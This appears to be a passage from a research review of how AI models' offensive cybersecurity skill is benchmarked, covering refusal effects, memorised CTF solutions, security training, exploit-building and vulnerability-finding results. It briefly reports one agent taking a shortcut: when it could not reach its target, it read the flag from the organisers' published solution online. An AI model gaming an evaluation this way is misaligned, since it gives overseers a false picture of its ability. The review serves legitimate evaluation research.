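The same models performed well on defensive work. Kassianik and colleagues also gave them 31 questions from BOTS v1, a public exercise in which players use security logs to investigate simulated attacks. Sol refused none of its 93 runs and earned 91% of the points. Fable 5 refused five and earned 88%. Their low Cybench scores thus resulted from safeguards against offensive work, with no sign of a general weakness in security.

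The user's level of access can also affect the result. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two access tiers for approved defenders. One provides general models, including Sol, with safeguards adapted to defensive work, and the other provides models trained specifically for security. Kassianik and colleagues ran some of their GPT-5.6 tests after passing only the first level of OpenAI's verification, which doesn't give access to OpenAI's specialised security model.

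The best remedy is to test models with the filters off, as AISI did for the Zero Energy range. Researchers who can't turn the filters off can report how often each model refused and leave out models that refused most of their runs. Without these steps, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may look stronger than closed ones only because they refuse less.

### Recalled solutions and exposed flags

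Published solutions could produce all three parts of the pattern. Players and organisers often post explanations, called write-ups, after a competition ends. Newer models are usually trained on more recent text, so their training data may include more write-ups. A model that has memorised the answer can solve a challenge every time in very few actions.

Milner and colleagues looked for signs of this in records of agents' actions. They ran six strong models on 240 challenges from four public collections, including Cybench, and analysed the 1,056 runs in which the correct flag appeared. Two AI judges labelled each action, and software then traced where the flag first appeared and whether an attack had come before it. Human reviewers classified all 127 flags that first appeared in the model's reasoning.

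| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked it out by reasoning, as human reviewers confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Found it exposed, with no attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Milner and colleagues treat the last three rows, 16.2% of the flags, as unsupported. Most of these were exposed flags, which agents could read without breaking into anything. Only nine flags came from the model's memory. In one of those runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the file it needed, but it described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the correct flag. In a separate run, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target, so it found the organisers' published solution online and read the flag there.

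The labels appear fairly reliable. Security researchers checked a sample of 92 runs without seeing the original verdicts. They agreed with the label on 93.5% of the solves marked as genuine and 86.7% of those marked as lacking a demonstrated attack. A program that looked only at the command that first revealed the flag could barely distinguish the two groups, so researchers need to examine the whole run.

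These shortcuts don't seem to explain the differences between the six models. When Milner and colleagues counted only flags that followed an attack, every model's score fell by a similar proportion, between 17.4% and 22.6%. The choice of model explained no more of the variation than expected by chance. But all six models were among the strongest available, so the results can't show whether shortcuts help newer models more than much older ones.

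The order of the models was less stable. The rank correlation between the original and stricter scores was 0.60 overall, ranging from −0.06 on the Hack The Box collection to 0.88 on Cybench. The stricter scores also exclude 115 flags that agents legitimately worked out by reasoning, so some of these changes reflect the scoring rule more than cheating. Small adjustments can also easily reorder six models whose scores are close together.

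The audit also can't detect every use of memory. If a model remembers the method from a write-up and then carries out the attack, the run counts as genuine, even though the model skipped the search for the weakness, which may be the hardest part. Such recall would make runs short and consistent and leave little trace. The nine recalled flags are therefore a lower limit on the influence of published solutions.

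Comparing scores on older and live challenges gives a rough upper limit on the effect of recall. *CTFusion* enters agents in live competitions, before write-ups exist. Milner and colleagues report that its agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in the older NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% of the live ones. Recall could explain some of that gap, but the live challenges may also have been harder. Internet access can also inflate scores. Adding web search raised one agent's score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of its flags came from public solutions.

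*CTFusion* ranked GPT-4.1 first, Gemini 2.5 Flash second and Claude 3.5 Sonnet third on both the old and the live challenges. This is only weak evidence against recall from training data as an explanation, because two unrelated rankings of three models would match one time in six. The size of each model's drop from old to live challenges would be more informative. If recall is important, models with more recent training data should drop more than older ones.

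Kassianik and colleagues tested whether models could answer BOTS v1 questions without the evidence they needed, by removing the tools that gave access to the security logs. Models still answered a substantial share of the questions, and the share varied between models. A public benchmark of this kind can therefore favour the models that have memorised the most of it, even when all of them use the same harness and budget.

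### New and unpublished challenges

New challenges remove the most direct form of recall, because no model can have seen the solution. Models can still use general knowledge of security, which is fair because an expert would use it too. If stronger models keep their lead on new challenges, memorised answers can't be the main reason for that lead.

The available evidence suggests that newer models also do better on tasks whose solutions they are unlikely to have seen in training. AISI reports that success on Irregular's hardest challenges rose from near zero to about 60%, and both organisations keep private test sets. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes models from 18 months earlier as routinely failing even at basic tasks, such as analysing simple programs for memory errors. The 30 challenges in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* had no official public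 solutions, and GPT-5 solved 19 of them, compared with nine for GPT-4.1. OpenAI's newest models also did clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the newly built Zero Energy range.

Models may be able to solve many public security tests from memory. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* notes that the tests that still challenge the best models often rely on documented flaws, public write-ups or known attack routes. Irregular's alternative uses real systems with no planted flaws and doesn't tell models where to look. Its tasks should be much harder to solve from memory, but their difficulty is also hard to judge in advance because they have no known solution.

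A challenge also doesn't stay new for long. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* withheld its written solutions but published records of its agents' runs, and a later model could learn the attacks from the successful runs. To compare an old and a new model fairly, researchers have to run both on challenges that neither could have seen, either held back or newly written. They also need to check new challenges for exposed flags and misconfigured networks, which can let an agent skip the intended work even when no solution is online.

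## Does security ability come from general improvement or from security training?

Security ability probably comes from both general improvement and security training, although outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to any particular model from Anthropic or OpenAI. Security ability has grown at about the same pace as software engineering ability, which suggests that general improvement drives both. But security training clearly also helps, since training an open model on a few hundred solved security challenges raised its average score on three security benchmarks from 22% to 32%.

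If security ability comes mainly from general improvement, general scores should continue to predict it. If it depends on how much security training each developer does, two models with the same general score could differ widely in security ability.

### The case for general improvement

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" rather than to explicit training for it. They say the same improvements made the model better at fixing flaws.

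General improvement could plausibly produce security ability because much security work resembles ordinary debugging. In a typical attempt, Mythos Preview read the source code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and repeated this until it either reported a bug or concluded that it had none to report. A model that is better at understanding unfamiliar code and working for hours without help should also be better at this work.

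Growth rates also fit this explanation. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete with 80% success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering tasks. At those rates, task length would grow about sixfold in a year for security and sevenfold for software engineering. The difference is within the uncertainty of AISI's estimate, which varies from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single model is left out.

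Similar growth rates don't prove a common cause, however, since developers may have worked on both kinds of task at once. Another argument for general improvement is that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came from different companies, both rose well above AISI's trend within a short period. But that could also have happened because both companies did more security training.

If security ability comes mainly from general improvement, any developer that makes its models better at coding, reasoning and working alone will also make them better at attacking software, even if it doesn't intend to.

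### The case for security training

The rival explanation is that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview directly on security tasks, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Security tasks suit this method because open-source software provides a vast supply of practice targets, and a program can usually check whether an attack worked. A company that already trains models to write and run code has most of the necessary infrastructure. If it also tests its models for dangerous security skills, it already has some tasks to train on.

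Mythos Preview's gains were also very uneven. Opus 4.6 produced a working Firefox exploit in two of several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so in 181 of 250. We would expect such a large jump in one skill from training aimed at that skill.

General improvement can also cause sudden jumps, because an exploit requires many steps to go right. But the improvement at each step would still have to be large. Suppose an exploit takes ten equally difficult steps, and Opus 4.6 made 250 attempts, as Mythos Preview did. Opus 4.6's success rate of 0.8% would then imply a 38% chance of failure at each step, and Mythos Preview's 72% would imply about 3%. Real steps aren't equally difficult, though, and learning to do one especially hard step could produce much of the jump. This may well have happened, since almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws.

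In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 proportionally more at the hardest attacks than at basic crashes. Carlini and colleagues ran models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash they caused from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of the program's execution. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the lowest two tiers, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten targets and Opus 4.6 on none. Either broad improvement or security training could have made basic crashes about twice as common and the hardest attacks possible for the first time.

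### What developers say about their training

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) says that Claude's earlier success on CTF challenges was a by-product of building generally useful assistants. It describes how a small team deliberately improved Claude Sonnet 4.5 at finding flaws in code, fixing them and testing simulated networks for weaknesses. The team avoided improving skills that clearly favour attackers, such as advanced exploitation.

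Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on Cybench with one attempt per challenge than Opus 4.1, released two months earlier, scored with ten. Anthropic credits its team's security work for Sonnet 4.5 matching or beating Opus 4.1 at security. But Sonnet 4.5 also had other improvements, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the security work. Defensive training may also have helped with offensive tasks, since finding a flaw is often the first step in both.

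OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls the model the first that OpenAI had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. Compared with its predecessor, the model improved by 10 percentage points on CTF challenges:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF challenges | 67.4% | 77.6% | +10.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 56.4% | 56.8% | +0.4 |
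| SWE-Lancer IC Diamond (programming) | 76.0% | 81.4% | +5.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 64.0% | 77.3% | +13.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 38.2% | 64.7% | +26.5 |

The security training may have helped, but better command-line skills could explain the CTF gain without it. CTF challenges require command-line work, and the model improved even more at that than at CTFs. The CTF gain looks like the result of security training if it is compared only with SWE-Bench Pro, where the score barely changed.

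According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the company also experimented during training with ways to reduce the model's security abilities more than its other abilities. Opus 4.7 still improved on Opus 4.6 across a range of benchmarks. The experiment suggests that Anthropic thought it could at least partly separate security ability from general capability, but it doesn't show that Anthropic succeeded. Opus 4.7 is weaker at security than Mythos Preview, but it is also less capable in general, which could explain the difference.

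### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't directly test Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview, because that would require access to the tasks and data used in training. The word "explicitly" also allows for the possibility that the model learned about security without anyone setting out to teach it to attack. It could have learned from write-ups on public websites, or from programming tasks in which the bug to fix happens to be a security flaw. It is also unclear whether the statement rules out any contribution from earlier work, such as the training of Sonnet 4.5, which may have carried over to later models.

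The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with security tasks and once without. Only the developer could do this for a model as large as Mythos Preview. Outsiders can run the experiment on smaller open models, although the results may not hold for larger ones. They can also check whether a model is better at security than its general scores would predict.

### Mythos Preview's lead on the Cyber ECI

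Epoch AI created the Cyber ECI from about fifteen security benchmarks. Most test whether a model can build an exploit, and only one, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defence. In its description of the method, Epoch AI counts 34 added benchmarks. These are probably the same collection, because the total is 34 if AISI's four challenge tiers, AISI's two ranges, the two versions of OpenAI's CTF test and OpenAI's 15 ranges are counted separately.

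To calculate the index, Epoch AI first fits the security benchmarks and the general ones together, then applies the method it uses for other subjects. It repeats the fit on resampled data to estimate the uncertainty. A model's lead over the trend, in months, is

months ahead = (model's Cyber ECI − trend value at its release date) / monthly rise in the trend

If the trend rises 1.2 points a month, a model 8.4 points above it is seven months ahead.

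Epoch AI estimates that the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Both models therefore appear to be ahead of the trend, but the gap between them is uncertain. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and roughly symmetrical, the 90% interval for the four-month gap runs from about −1 to 9 months. The interval could be narrower, because both estimates use the same trend line and some of their errors may cancel out.

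Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from large gains on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's test on blockchain contracts, all of which involve carrying out attacks. A collection with more defensive tasks might give a different result. Epoch AI also has to estimate the highest achievable score on some tests. It uses 65% for ExploitGym because many of the flaws probably can't give an attacker full control, but it reports similar results with any ceiling of 50% or more.

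A fair comparison would require knowing where the same models fall relative to the general ECI trend. Available evidence suggests that Mythos Preview also made a large general advance. Anthropic reports a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis that discusses the ECI, estimates that Anthropic made about six months of normal progress in two months, though its title implies more than eight months of progress. If Opus 4.6 was on the general trend, these figures would put Mythos Preview roughly four to six months ahead of that trend.

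That is slightly less than its estimated seven-month lead in security and well within the interval of 3 to 13 months, so these figures don't show that security improved unusually fast. The comparison is rough, since the general figure measures progress since Opus 4.6 and the security figure measures distance from a trend across many models. Anthropic also uses an internal version of the ECI, whose values may differ from Epoch AI's.

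If better data showed that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead in security but only one month ahead in general capability, security training would be the obvious explanation for the gap, but there are others. Anthropic might have trained the model heavily on writing code and operating software, which matter more for security tests than for the general index. The security tests might also have allowed larger token budgets, or the model might have refused less often.

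Equal leads wouldn't rule out security training either, because intensive training on both security and general subjects could raise both indexes by the same amount.

The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in security ability, and the released version was much stronger. Since both are versions of the same model, the difference probably came from later training rather than from a larger model. Epoch AI gives the early checkpoint a Cyber ECI but no general ECI, so it isn't clear whether the later training improved the model broadly or mainly at security.

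### Training on 486 solved attempts

The clearest evidence that security training works comes from Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*. They turned 658 challenges from a public teaching archive into a practice environment and ran two open models on them, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder. These models solved 274 challenges. The researchers kept at most two successful attempts per challenge, removed those that were too long, and trained three smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the remaining 486.

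They tested the smaller models on 323 challenges from InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, after removing three practice challenges that also appeared in the tests. The scores are pass@1 across all three benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.9% | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% | 25.7% | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 9.9 |

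The numbers in the names give each model's size in billions of parameters. After training, the 14B model outscored the untrained 32B model, so a small amount of security practice improved the score more than a doubling in size did. The trained 32B model also slightly outscored DeepSeek-V3 (30.3%) and clearly outscored Qwen3-Coder (24.5%), the two models it had learned from.

Its scores rose on all three benchmarks, from 65.9% to 83.5% on InterCode-CTF, from 4.7% to 10.4% on NYU CTF Bench and from 5.0% to 17.5% on Cybench. Together, these gains are equivalent to solving about 32 more challenges. Half of those are in InterCode-CTF, which contains high-school-level problems, and only five are in Cybench.

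The results also suggest that models with greater general capability gain more from security training. The largest model started with the highest score and gained the most from the same practice. If this pattern holds for frontier models, each improvement to the underlying model would also increase the gain from security training, so it would make little sense to divide a security score into a part due to general improvement and a part due to security training.

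It is harder to say what the models learned, because they practised and took the tests in the same harness, with the same limit of 40 turns. Some of the gain may have come from learning to use the harness's tools or work within the limit, rather than from learning about security. A useful control would be to train the same models on 486 successful programming attempts in that harness. If their CTF scores rose just as much, the improvement would have little to do with security knowledge.

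Adding more training examples may not keep helping at the same rate. Zhuo and colleagues found that the 32B model's score rose almost in a straight line as they increased the number of examples to 486. But a version of the same model trained on 9,464 synthetic attempts in an earlier project, Cyber-Zero, scored 33.4%, only 1.5 points higher with almost 20 times as many examples. Each synthetic attempt may have been less useful, because Cyber-Zero didn't check them by running real challenges.

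### More skill or fewer refusals?

Security training can also raise a model's score without making it more skilled, by making it more willing to attempt the task. A simple way to separate the two is

success rate = share of tasks attempted × success rate on attempted tasks

Suppose a model can solve half of a set of tasks but attempts only 2% of them. Its score is 1%. If training makes it attempt 95%, its score rises to 47.5%, even though it has learned nothing new about security. This assumes that the tasks it refuses are no harder than the others.

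The attempt rates in this example are close to real ones. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI trained further to improve at certain security tasks and to refuse fewer of them. OpenAI measured how often each model completed requests for advanced security work, such as developing exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, and Sol completed 1.5%. Sol still completed only 2.0% when OpenAI gave it the access it offers to approved defenders, which removes the external filters, so almost all of the refusals must have come from Sol itself rather than the filters.

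GPT-5.6-Cyber's results on tests of skill are much more mixed:

| Test | Better model |
|---|---|
| ExploitGym: turning known flaws into working exploits | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Finding new flaws and judging their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Finding flaws and writing reports on them | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| ExploitBench: harder exploits with more protections left on | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The extra training seems to have made GPT-5.6-Cyber better at some of the tasks OpenAI trained it for and slightly worse elsewhere. If the training had improved its security ability in general, it should have done at least as well as Sol on all four tests. OpenAI says the improvement was too small to reach its "Critical" level for security, the highest in its risk framework. It attributes the lower score for reports to the model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed ones, so that score may be a poor measure of the model's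 ability to find flaws.

Even the gain on ExploitGym may not be entirely due to skill, because Sol could have refused some tasks, which would have lowered its score. It is unlikely to have refused most work of this kind, since it did best on ExploitBench, which also requires building exploits.

Safeguards can also hide a general model's security skill. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on security tasks because its filters send those tasks to Opus 4.8, so we can't tell from Fable 5's scores whether its general improvements also made it better at security. Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes in the same system card, completed 36.7% of runs on a test of full attacks, compared with 16.6% for Opus 4.8.

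The OpenAI comparison is also harder to interpret because GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason longer and use more tokens than Sol. This could help it on tests with generous limits and hurt it on tests with strict ones. On ExploitBench, Sol led under the standard limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600.

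## Do all kinds of security task follow general capability equally?

No. As models get stronger, they improve most at building exploits and carrying out long attacks on simulated networks. They improve unevenly on single challenges and very little on general security quizzes, where most recent models already do well. They also find more unknown flaws in software, but some of that increase comes from more searching. There is too little data on defensive work to say how closely it follows general capability.

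Few of the studies below report a general capability score for each model, so most of the evidence comes from comparing a newer model with an older one, or comparing models that clearly differ on other tests.

### Security knowledge

Among the older models that Ren and colleagues tested, accuracy on security quizzes correlated closely with general capability. Recent models score so similarly on these quizzes that the scores are little help in judging which model is better at practical work.

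*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combines tests from five categories: CTF challenges, matches between teams that attack and defend at the same time, cyber ranges, security knowledge and privacy. The researchers work at Alias Robotics, a security company, and two of the models they tested, alias0 and alias1, are the company's own. The quiz column below gives each model's average score on four quizzes, and "Base" is a set of 23 introductory CTF challenges.

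| Model | Quizzes | Base | Cybench | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias0 | 79% | 67% | 14% | 30% |
| alias1 | 77% | 67% | 31% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 58% | 28% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72% | 45% | 10% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 75% | 46% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 54% | 18% | – |

The four models with quiz results scored within seven points of each other, but on Cybench the best of them solved three times as many challenges as the worst. alias0 had the highest quiz average but solved fewer than half as many Cybench challenges as alias1. GPT-5 solved nearly three times as many as Qwen3-32B, though the two almost tied on the quizzes.

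Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that knowing about security doesn't imply being able to attack or defend. Their main argument is that models score 70–89% on knowledge and only 20–50% on practical work. This is weak evidence, because percentages depend on how hard the questions are, and people would show the same gap if they took an easy quiz and a hard practical exam. The stronger evidence is that quiz scores didn't predict how the models ranked on practical work. But the study compared only four models with similar quiz scores, and such a narrow range would hide much of any real link between knowledge and practical skill.

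Specialised knowledge doesn't always improve much with model size. In *CyberCertBench*, accuracy on questions from Cisco's networking certifications rose steadily with size. On the hardest third of the questions about the ISA/IEC 62443 industrial standards, size made almost no difference, and even the largest open-weight models scored below 40%. That third contains only about 18 questions, so the estimate is rough. On questions about configuring Fortinet's security products, the best score was 62.4%, well below the 80% pass mark.

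This is likely because public web text contains plenty of general security advice but little about individual vendors' procedures or the wording of formal standards. A model's knowledge of these specifics probably depends more on what its developer includes in the training data than on its general capability.

### Single challenges and working exploits

Scores on single challenges usually rise quickly until a model solves nearly all of them, but some skills lag behind. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of its 22 short challenges at least once. Evading detection was the only area where Astra sometimes failed, so both unsolved challenges must involve it. Astra also did barely better in that area than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two challenges may be too hard for either model, in which case the average could stay flat even if Astra is somewhat better at evasion.

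Models differ much more in their ability to build exploits. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 known flaws, each with a description and an input that triggers it. The agent had two hours to turn each flaw into an attack that runs unauthorised code and retrieves a secret string. A second AI system then checked that the agent had used the intended flaw rather than an easier way in. In the main runs, the researchers switched off the usual software defences and the models' safeguards.

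| Model | Working exploits (of 898) | Ordinary programs (of 520) | Browser engine (of 185) | Linux kernel (of 193) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A model can be fairly good at making a program crash and still almost never take control of it. Opus 4.6 succeeded on two-thirds of the tasks in CyberGym, where a model only has to trigger a known flaw, but it built a tenth as many exploits as Mythos Preview.

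Opus 4.7 is an exception to the general pattern. It did better than Opus 4.6 on a range of other benchmarks but built half as many exploits. Its runs lasted 14 minutes on average, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, so it seems to have stopped early. It may have been unwilling to continue or given up too easily. Anthropic's attempt to limit its security abilities during training could also have contributed.

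Training aimed at one kind of task doesn't always help with another. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compared related open models on CTF challenges and found that extra training on coding sometimes raised their scores and sometimes lowered them sharply. Training on exploit development helped a model progress from triggering flaws to building parts of an exploit, but the model still couldn't take full control of the target.

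### Long attacks

Models also differ more on long attacks than on short challenges. Irregular measured average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage scenarios. Astra completed nine of the ten at least once. As with "The Last Ones", small improvements at each stage can add up to a large improvement in the completion rate.

If long attacks require more of a model than short challenges do, a model that trails the leaders should trail them by more on long attacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. The short tests were 70 tasks, each attempted five times with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On the long attack, "The Last Ones", each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

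| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model, short tasks | Comparable closed model, "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

Both open-weight models were further behind on the range. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to stage 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next stage or the ability to keep a long plan going. If it was the second, the range partly measures a general skill that short challenges barely test.

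AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. Measuring the lag in months is also imprecise. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about three months apart, so the whole difference in GLM-5.2's lag comes from matching one of these models rather than the other. The short tasks may also have been too easy to reveal the full gap, since only eight of the 70 were at expert level. However, the open models still matched the same closed models when AISI used all 96 of its tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per attempt.

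AISI didn't try to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly overstated how far behind they were.

### Finding unknown flaws

Measuring how well a model finds flaws that nobody knows about is much harder. Researchers can't calculate what share of a program's flaws a model found, because they don't know how many there are. They can count how many known flaws it rediscovers, but then it gets no credit for finding a different, genuine flaw. Known flaws may also appear in its training data.

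Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid these problems in *SWE-Test*. They ran a fuzzer, which tests a program automatically with huge numbers of varied inputs, for 72 hours on each of 11 widely used programs. They then gave each model 12 hours per program to reach code the fuzzer had missed and look for bugs along the way. The score for new code reached runs from 0 to 1. In a separate test on 60 tasks, the model had to write an input that reached a particular point in a program, with feedback on how close it was.

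| Model | New code reached | Confirmed bugs | Specified points reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.31 | 7 | 55% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 5 | 42% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.30 | 4 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.28 | 2 | 35% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.25 | 0 | 30% |

(The first two columns for Qwen3.8-Max come from a preview version.)

The models reached similar amounts of new code, but one found seven bugs and another found none. The models ranked in almost the same order on the separate test as they did by bug count, which suggests that understanding code well enough to reach a chosen point also helps a model find bugs. But the counts are small. If two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to none about 2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as seven to four more than half the time. The bugs also include hangs and incorrect results, which aren't necessarily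 security flaws. All five models come from Chinese developers, so the results don't show how the leading American models compare.

The harness also made a large difference here. GLM-5.2 reached 42% of the specified points with Claude Code but only 10% with Terminus 2, a generic harness.

Irregular's FrontierCyber includes some challenges that a model can solve using a known flaw and others that require it to find a new one. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system. This is good evidence that a newer model can be better at finding flaws in the same targets, but the totals combine finding and exploiting flaws, so they don't show how much of the gain came from each.

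Public records show a sharp rise in discoveries. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in early April and given selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing.

That programme also included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models. An organisation that searches three times as much code may find nearly three times as many flaws, even if its model is no better than the last one. The rise therefore doesn't measure how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws for the same money. A test on a fixed set of programs suggests a moderate improvement. Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80% for the newer Mythos 5.

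Results on curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, show how much the target matters. Its founder describes them in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) and an accompanying post. Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team judged one to be a real vulnerability of low severity, one an ordinary bug, and three false alarms. Earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in less than a year. The founder saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was significantly better than those tools, though he acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find.

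Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found. But an update soon afterwards fixed 18 vulnerabilities in curl, including one that had been in the code since 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). Even if the 18 include the one Mythos Preview found, its scan missed at least 17 others. It was a single scan that someone else ran on the curl team's behalf, so more runs or better instructions might have found more.

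The increase in good security reports to curl also began around March 2026, before the announcement of Mythos Preview. This suggests that wider use of existing models caused at least part of the increase.

### Can small models find the same flaws?

Fort claims in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models can do much of the same work as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. His company, AISLE, sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities and benefits if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model. He took flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview, isolated the relevant code, and asked other models to assess it. All eight recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Results varied much more on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, and only one model worked out the full problem.

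Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it among thousands of files. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated yes and no* makes this objection and adds that Fort gave the models hints. In a reply, Fort called the tests of small models "toy experiments" and pointed to AISLE's separate record of finding new flaws in heavily tested software. AISLE achieved that record with its whole system, so it doesn't show what a small model can do alone.

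In a follow-up test, Fort gave six models the FreeBSD code before and after the flaw was fixed, three times each. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed code. A model that reported flaws everywhere would score perfectly on a test that contained only flawed code. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model that caught all ten and wrongly flagged two-thirds of the others would produce 6,660 false alarms. The real rate would probably be lower, since most safe code looks less suspicious than recently fixed code.

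Stronger models may therefore have the clearest advantage in avoiding false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview raises fewer of them and judges severity better, partly because it can build an exploit to check whether a flaw is real. Skill at building exploits would then also make it more useful for finding flaws. But larger models don't always raise fewer false alarms. In Fort's test of one simple piece of Java code that looks dangerous but isn't, several small models gave the right answer and many larger ones did not, though one snippet is too little to establish a trend.

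### Defensive tasks

In CAIBench's matches, each team had 20 minutes to attack its opponent's services while protecting its own. Against GPT-5, alias1 won on two of ten machines, lost on four and tied on four. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues treat win rates of 20–40% as evidence that models struggle with this work, but a win rate depends on the opponent, and two excellent teams could tie every time. Their records of service failures during the matches are better evidence of poor defence. The score also combines attack and defence, so it can't show whether stronger models improve at both.

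Researchers have built tests for other defensive work. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how well agents investigate a system after a break-in and recommend repairs. It also describes earlier tests of analysing malware and searching security logs. Researchers would need to run the same wide range of models on these tests, on attack tests and on general ones to find out whether defensive skill follows general capability. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both did well in Kassianik and colleagues' log investigation, but two strong models with similar scores aren't enough to show a trend.

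### What uneven gains mean for a single scale

Uneven gains don't by themselves show that security requires several separate abilities. The formula behind the ECI allows for them, because each test has its own slope. Rearranging it gives

log-odds of success = α(C − D)

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. For two models with capabilities *C₁* and *C₂*, the difficulty *D* cancels out:

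gain in log-odds = α(C₂ − C₁)

If one scale is enough, each gain equals the same difference in capability multiplied by the test's slope. Irregular's results for Sol and Astra give these gains:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 49 | 2.3 |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 15 | 0.9 |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 22 | 1.1 |
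| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | 0 | – |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 32 | 1.4 |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% | 1 | 0.04 |

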